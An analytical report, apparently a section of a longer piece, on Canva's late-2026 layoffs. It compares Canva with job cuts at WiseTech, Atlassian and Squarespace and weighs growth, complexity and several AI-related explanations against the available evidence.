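Three other software companies did cut jobs in 2026, and two of them are Canva's neighbours in Sydney.

WiseTech Global makes CargoWise, software that freight companies use to manage shipments and customs paperwork. On 25 February it announced that it would cut about 2,000 jobs, close to 30% of its workforce, over two financial years. Product development and customer service faced the deepest cuts. Chief executive Zubin Appoo explained the cuts by saying that the era of engineers mainly writing code by hand was over, and he presented AI as a way to do the same work with far fewer people.

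WiseTech was talking about AI that its own staff use, which is a different connection between AI and jobs from the one Figma's accounts might suggest. If an engineer with an AI agent can do the work of two, WiseTech saves a salary and pays a much smaller computing bill. It had less reason to fear the cost of popular AI features, because its customers are businesses that pay to move goods and it has nothing like Canva's hundreds of millions of free users.

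Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking program Jira, announced about 1,600 job cuts on 11 March, or roughly 10% of its staff. Co-founder and chief executive Mike Cannon-Brookes told employees that the savings would help pay for more investment in AI and in sales to large companies, and strengthen Atlassian's finances. He denied that the company was simply replacing people with AI, but said it would be dishonest to pretend that AI didn't affect the skills Atlassian needed or the number of people it needed in some areas.

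Cannon-Brookes was therefore describing two effects. AI reduced the need for some jobs, and spending on AI left less money for them. The second effect can lead to layoffs even in jobs that AI can't do. For example, a company could lay off a recruiter and spend the salary on computing.

His statement doesn't include a breakdown of the spending. "Investment in AI" can mean researchers, chips or the inference bill for existing features, and only the inference bill slowed Canva's release. Atlassian has also relied on both outside laboratories' models and open-weight models that it runs itself, while Canva trains some of its models from scratch.

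Squarespace, an American company that lets customers build websites from templates, cut 19% of its staff the day before Canva's note. Canva's changes affect 1,271 people, or 22% of its staff, but not all of them are leaving. If fewer than about 1,100 leave, Squarespace will have cut a larger share of its staff than Canva.

The two announcements are unlikely to be connected, since Perkins said she had spent months thinking about the restructuring. Squarespace competes with Canva for people who want a simple website, so AI tools that build one on request may have put some of the same pressure on both companies. The size and timing of Squarespace's cut aren't evidence of that pressure, and they don't show whether the company had a growing AI bill or its own models.

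### How Canva compares

The other companies resemble Canva in different ways:

| Company | Did management connect job cuts to AI? | Were AI costs rising? | Was it building its own models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canva | Partly: it cited new technology that changes what customers expect | Yes, enough to slow a major release | Yes, alongside rented models |
| Figma | No round of cuts announced | Yes | Yes, alongside rented models |
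| WiseTech | Yes, as a way to do the work with fewer people | Not a reason it gave for the cuts | Not a reason it gave for the cuts |
| Atlassian | Yes, as something to fund and as a change in the skills it needs | It planned to invest more | It mainly used outside and open-weight models |

Figma is the most useful of these comparisons because it shares Canva's AI costs, market and plan to build models, but kept expanding. Those costs don't force a company to cut jobs, at least while its revenue is growing by more than 40% a year. Canva's slower growth is the most obvious difference, though Figma is also much smaller and has fewer free users.

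WiseTech and Atlassian, both Australian software companies, openly named AI as a reason for cutting jobs in early 2026, so Canva's more general wording in November was a choice. It could mean that AI played a smaller part in Canva's layoffs, or equally that Canva had more to lose by naming AI, because it sells AI to designers and had already upset its own staff over the subject in March.

The reasons managers give are weak evidence for or against AI being the cause of layoffs. WiseTech and Atlassian are listed companies, and "AI lets us work with fewer people" appeals to shareholders more than "we hired too many" or "sales are disappointing". A list of the tasks AI took over, or a budget showing where the saved salaries went, would be better evidence, but neither company's announcement included either.

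This group is also a poor basis for estimating how often AI leads to layoffs. WiseTech, Atlassian and Squarespace are included because they cut jobs, which leaves out the many software companies that adopted AI and kept their staff. Their businesses also differ from Canva's. A freight company can't easily stop using WiseTech's customs software, whereas someone who uses Canva to make a poster twice a year can try ChatGPT instead.

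## The reasons given for the cuts, tested

In her November note to staff, Melanie Perkins wrote that Canva's growth had slowed for the first time in a decade. She also said that people spent too much time navigating the organisation, that working across 37 countries made complex problems harder to solve, and that small changes would not be enough. She mentioned "new technology", but Information Age said she avoided referring directly to generative AI.

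Four other explanations do involve AI. AI features may cost Canva too much to run, customers may be using other AI tools instead, AI may let fewer employees do the same work, or Canva may plan to spend the savings on in-house models. Any of these could be true alongside Perkins's own reasons.

Several of these reasons depend on how many people leave, which Canva hasn't disclosed. The table uses a staff of about 5,800, which Canva's figures imply, and an invented average salary of $150,000.

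| People who leave (assumed) | Share of staff | Wages saved per year | Extra work per remaining employee to keep output the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5% | $45 million | 5% |
| 600 | 10% | $90 million | 12% |
| 900 | 16% | $135 million | 18% |

Everyone who leaves gets at least six months' salary, so Canva would see little of this money before about May 2027.

### Canva's own reasons

Canva's growth did slow, from a third or more in 2025 to an expected 20% in 2026. Canva had earlier forecast 30% for 2026, so it seems to have expected some slowing before it ran into trouble with Canva AI 2.0.

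Slower growth is most likely to lead to job cuts at a company that has hired for faster growth. The Age's *Aussie Tech Giant Pauses Work, Devotes Entire Week to AI* (2026) put Canva's staff at 5,300 in May. If Canva had about 5,800 in November, its workforce grew by 9% in six months, although some of the added staff may have come from companies it bought.

The lower forecast probably means about $300 million less revenue in 2026 than Canva had planned. That would pay 2,000 people for a year at $150,000 each. Even if Canva had spent a third of it on serving the extra customers, the rest would have paid more than 1,300 people. The gap is therefore large enough to explain the restructuring even if no work moved from people to AI, though AI could still have caused part of the gap.

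Perkins's complaint about complexity is also plausible. Canva's workforce has grown by about two-thirds since 2023, when it had 3,500 employees, but the number of possible pairs of colleagues has almost tripled, from 6.1 million to 16.8 million. Most of those pairs never need to speak to each other, but the need for coordination still tends to grow faster than headcount unless a company divides its work carefully. A feature that needs three teams' approval is a sign that the company hasn't divided its work this way.

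The 37 countries explain the relocations and the return to the office. None of the four AI explanations gives Canva much reason to move a product team to Sydney.

It is harder to check whether smaller changes would have been enough. Perkins wrote that she had explored "a wide range of alternatives", but the coverage doesn't describe them. Canva had already tried milder measures. In 2022 it adopted the motto "Fewer Things Well", which its head of people explained to Burton (2023) as fewer goals, fewer meetings and fewer hires. In June 2026 Cliff Obrecht said headcount growth would slow to 5%. A company that kept getting bigger and more complicated after these measures might reasonably conclude it needed a larger change, but that doesn't show the change had to affect 1,271 people.

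### AI features that cost too much to run

The Information headlined its story "Canva Lays Off Workers After AI Rollout Problems". The word "after" gives only the order of events, but readers are likely to infer that the problems caused the layoffs. Hinchliffe wrote that Canva had suffered a "double-whammy", one half of which was the cost of the AI features that users now demand.

Expensive AI could have led to job cuts in two ways. In the first, Canva AI 2.0 cost too much per task, so Canva slowed the release, sold fewer subscriptions than planned and could no longer afford its workforce. Perkins confirmed the high costs and the slower release in August, and in November she gave slower growth as a reason for the restructuring. Journalists have inferred the connection between the slower release and the slower growth, but the inference is a fairly small one.

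The timing doesn't fit well with the more direct explanation, that Canva is cutting wages to pay its computing bill. Canva had already reduced its cost per task by nearly 90% by August, and the job cuts won't save much until the middle of 2027. In the meantime, Canva has to pay for severance, relocations and $10,000 grants. A company that urgently needed cash for computing would probably limit free AI use or stop hiring first, since both save money immediately.

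The wage savings could still help later. Canva had 800 million AI uses a month around the end of 2025. At that rate, $135 million a year would cover 1.4 cents per use. If usage tripled, it would cover less than half a cent. That is useful money, but Canva has to make the agent itself cheaper, because it can't make an expensive one affordable for 265 million people mainly by cutting staff.

If AI costs were the main cause, Canva's growth should recover once it can afford to give everyone Canva AI 2.0. Its Australian accounts for 2026, probably due around April 2027, could also show whether computing costs rose faster than revenue, if Canva reports those costs separately. Figma's experience suggests that high AI costs don't force a company to cut staff while its revenue is growing quickly, so the AI-cost explanation has to include Canva's slower growth.

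### Customers who use other AI tools

The other half of Hinchliffe's double-whammy is that people can now use other AI tools to make things they once made in Canva. Information Age also wrote that Canva faces disruption from free generative AI tools, and Bloomberg's story in The Straits Times similarly described people no longer needing specialist programs. Slashdot's *Canva To Cut Or Relocate 22% of Global Workforce* (2026) quotes The Guardian on software companies competing with cheaper AI rivals while adding AI to their own products.

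These articles mostly describe the software industry. The main reporting on Canva itself is The Information's account of users turning to ChatGPT, which relies on one unnamed person. The number of articles that agree therefore makes the case look stronger than it is.

A café owner who needs a new menu twice a year might already pay for ChatGPT. If it can make a decent menu, the owner has an obvious reason to cancel Canva Pro, which costs $119 a year. If about 2.5 million people cancelled Pro or never subscribed, annual revenue would be $300 million lower. That is only 8% of Canva's 31 million paying users, so a fairly modest change in habits could account for the whole gap in the forecast.

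Perkins's remark about new technology fits this explanation better than the others. She was describing customers, not how Canva's employees work, when she wrote that it was changing what people make, how they make it and "what they expect from the products they use". Obrecht had also seen the danger in April, when he told Gordon (2026), "If we're not going to disrupt ourselves, then we're going to be disrupted".

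However, Canva's revenue was still growing by 25% in the second quarter. Capital Brief reported in June that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz ranked Canva as the third most-visited generative AI product on the web, behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The ranking shows that Canva still has a very large audience, but it is weaker evidence that people use its AI tools, because someone who visits Canva to edit an old template may count as a visitor to a generative AI product. It also doesn't show whether visitors pay.

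Cancellations would be the best evidence. If customers are leaving for chatbots, Canva should be losing more individuals who make occasional posters than companies whose staff share designs and brand templates. Its growth should also stay weak after the full release of Canva AI 2.0, whereas it should improve if the delayed release was the main problem. Canva hasn't published cancellation rates, and the full release hasn't happened yet, so outsiders can't separate the two explanations. The delay may also have added to the losses to chatbots by sending some users to ChatGPT.

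### Fewer employees for the same work

Bloomberg also wrote that companies are using AI "to operate with fewer workers". This claim, too, was about the industry, and the story contains no evidence that Canva had done so.

Information Age came closer, reporting that it "understands" AI tools are changing the skills Canva needs and how the company structures its teams. Journalists often use that word for information they trust but can't attribute to a named person, so this is reporting about Canva, though rather thin. It doesn't establish that Canva needs fewer people.

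AI could reduce the number of jobs in two ways. An engineer who directs coding agents might finish twice as much work, so a team would need fewer engineers. AI could also help a generalist do a specialist's job. A product designer who can get a good first draft of an email from a model may no longer need a colleague who writes only emails. This would fit Perkins's plan to merge narrow jobs into broader ones. One anonymous Slashdot commenter gave a second-hand account of other companies merging several web and graphic design jobs into one and keeping their most technical people, but Canva's specialists may do quite different work.

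Canva was serious about getting its staff to use AI. The Age reported that Canva paused normal work for a week in May so that all 5,300 employees could experiment with tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Canva also grades its engineers on their use of AI, and had previously laid off technical writers and given their work to engineers with AI tools. ChannelNews wrote that those layoffs made other employees worry about their own jobs.

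The growth in headcount is the main evidence against this explanation. The Age contrasted Canva's AI week with the job cuts at other Australian technology companies. Obrecht's planned 5% growth would have taken Canva from 5,300 people to 5,565, which is below the lowest total consistent with its November figures. Either Canva hired faster than he had indicated, or the counts cover slightly different groups or periods. Canva is unlikely to have kept adding people if it knew in the middle of the year that AI had made hundreds of them unnecessary. It probably expected AI to help a growing workforce produce more, and changed its mind when revenue disappointed.

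AI may still have made the cuts easier to accept. If 900 people left, the others would each have to do 18% more to keep output the same. Managers who have watched their engineers work with agents might think that achievable. But they might think the same if they expected to save everyone a day of meetings each week, so we can't tell from the size of the cuts whether they were counting on better tools or better organisation.

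A breakdown of the cuts by role would be more informative, but Greenwood reports that Canva hasn't published one. If AI replaced the work, the cuts should be concentrated in tasks that models do well, such as documentation, routine programming and software testing, and Canva shouldn't need to refill those positions. If it advertises many of the same jobs in Sydney in 2027, location was probably more important.

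### Savings that pay for in-house models

Canva does not appear to have said that the savings from the restructuring will pay for AI work, so the claim that they will is conjecture. Greenwood notes that the restructuring came as Canva "dramatically increases its investment in AI", but treats AI as background and doesn't claim that money is moving from wages to AI. Perkins promised to keep investing in Canva's products but didn't say where the money would come from.

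It is natural to guess that Canva cut jobs to help pay for its in-house AI, partly because Atlassian gave this as one reason for its own cuts in March. Canva would need to reduce its payroll, spend some of the savings on researchers and chips, and replace more expensive outside models with its own. The amounts are plausible. With the assumptions used earlier, 120 researchers and 1,000 training chips cost about $53.5 million a year, equal to the wages of roughly 360 people.

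But Canva was already paying for that research, and it released Craft and Brush before the job cuts had saved it any money. According to Greenwood, Canva described Brush as up to 69% faster at general design-editing tasks than its previous design agent, and 46% cheaper per editing task. These are Canva's own figures, and they don't show how Brush compares with the best outside model. If they are right, savings from the in-house models may cover part of the cost of developing their successors.

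Larger plans, such as training its own general language model, could cost Canva far more, and wage savings from mid-2027 might then matter a great deal. One would then expect new contracts for chips, more hiring at CORE, and few or no job losses among its researchers. These signs would not prove that the savings paid for the models, because a company pools money from its different parts. An internal budget or a statement from Perkins would be much better evidence.

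Brush and the layoffs coming about a week apart is weak evidence that they are connected, because Canva releases AI products so often that almost any event at the company will fall near one. For example, its head of design left a week after Canva announced Canva AI 2.0, but Capital Brief reported that he planned to focus on full-time parenting, his own creative projects and advisory work.

### Investors, commentators and staff

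Much of the praise for Perkins concerned the severance terms and the tone of her note. Hinchliffe also admired her account of where the company had gone wrong, and wrote that more companies should be so honest. The praise is partly fair, because Perkins admitted that growth had slowed and that Canva had become too complicated, which many chief executives would have put more vaguely. But she left out how many people would lose their jobs, and the passages that reporters quoted don't mention the AI costs she had discussed in August. Readers need that information to judge the reasons she gave.

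Creative Bloq's *Canva's mass layoffs are a warning sign for creative tech* said Canva was handling the layoffs in "the classiest way possible", but argued that companies such as Canva and Adobe had helped to spread AI image generation and were now suffering from it. It said their AI tools felt more like a "desperate fight for survival" than a push for growth. It noted that Adobe's shares had fallen by about 25% in a year and over 60% in five years, and that people could increasingly generate both design assets and their own design software.

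This is a version of the argument that customers are moving to other tools, and it has the same weakness. Adobe's share price reflects investors' fears about creative software, but it doesn't explain why Canva cut jobs. "Survival" also seems too strong for a company with revenue growing at 20% or more. The article is more persuasive about the choice Canva faced, which was to offer AI features and pay for every request, or probably lose customers to products that had them.

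Canva's investor Blackbird has strongly supported the company, but its published support predates the cuts. In *The same mission. A different mountain* (Baker, 2026), published the day after Canva AI 2.0 launched, Blackbird partner Rick Baker praised Perkins's vision, recalled backing her twelve years earlier, and wrote that Canva's most interesting chapter was still ahead. Blackbird's decision in August to lower its valuation of Canva is more informative than the essay, because the firm profits when others think highly of Canva and the lower valuation went against that interest. Blackbird does not appear to have commented publicly on the restructuring.

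Employees' worries about AI had been building for at least eighteen months. Australian Financial Review's *Canva, Atlassian Employees Seek Union Protection Amid AI Job Fears* (2025) reported in May, less than two months after Canva laid off the technical writers, that more workers at Canva and Atlassian were joining unions. Both companies had recently introduced AI policies. Over the following year, Canva mostly responded to such fears by denying particular plans. For example, it denied planning job cuts at Leonardo's video unit, and in March 2026 it said it had no plans for layoffs.

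No union appears to have commented publicly on the November cuts, and there has been little public criticism from Canva's staff. This is only weak evidence that staff accept the company's reasons, because people waiting to hear about severance, a new role or a move to Sydney have good reason not to criticise their employer in a newspaper.
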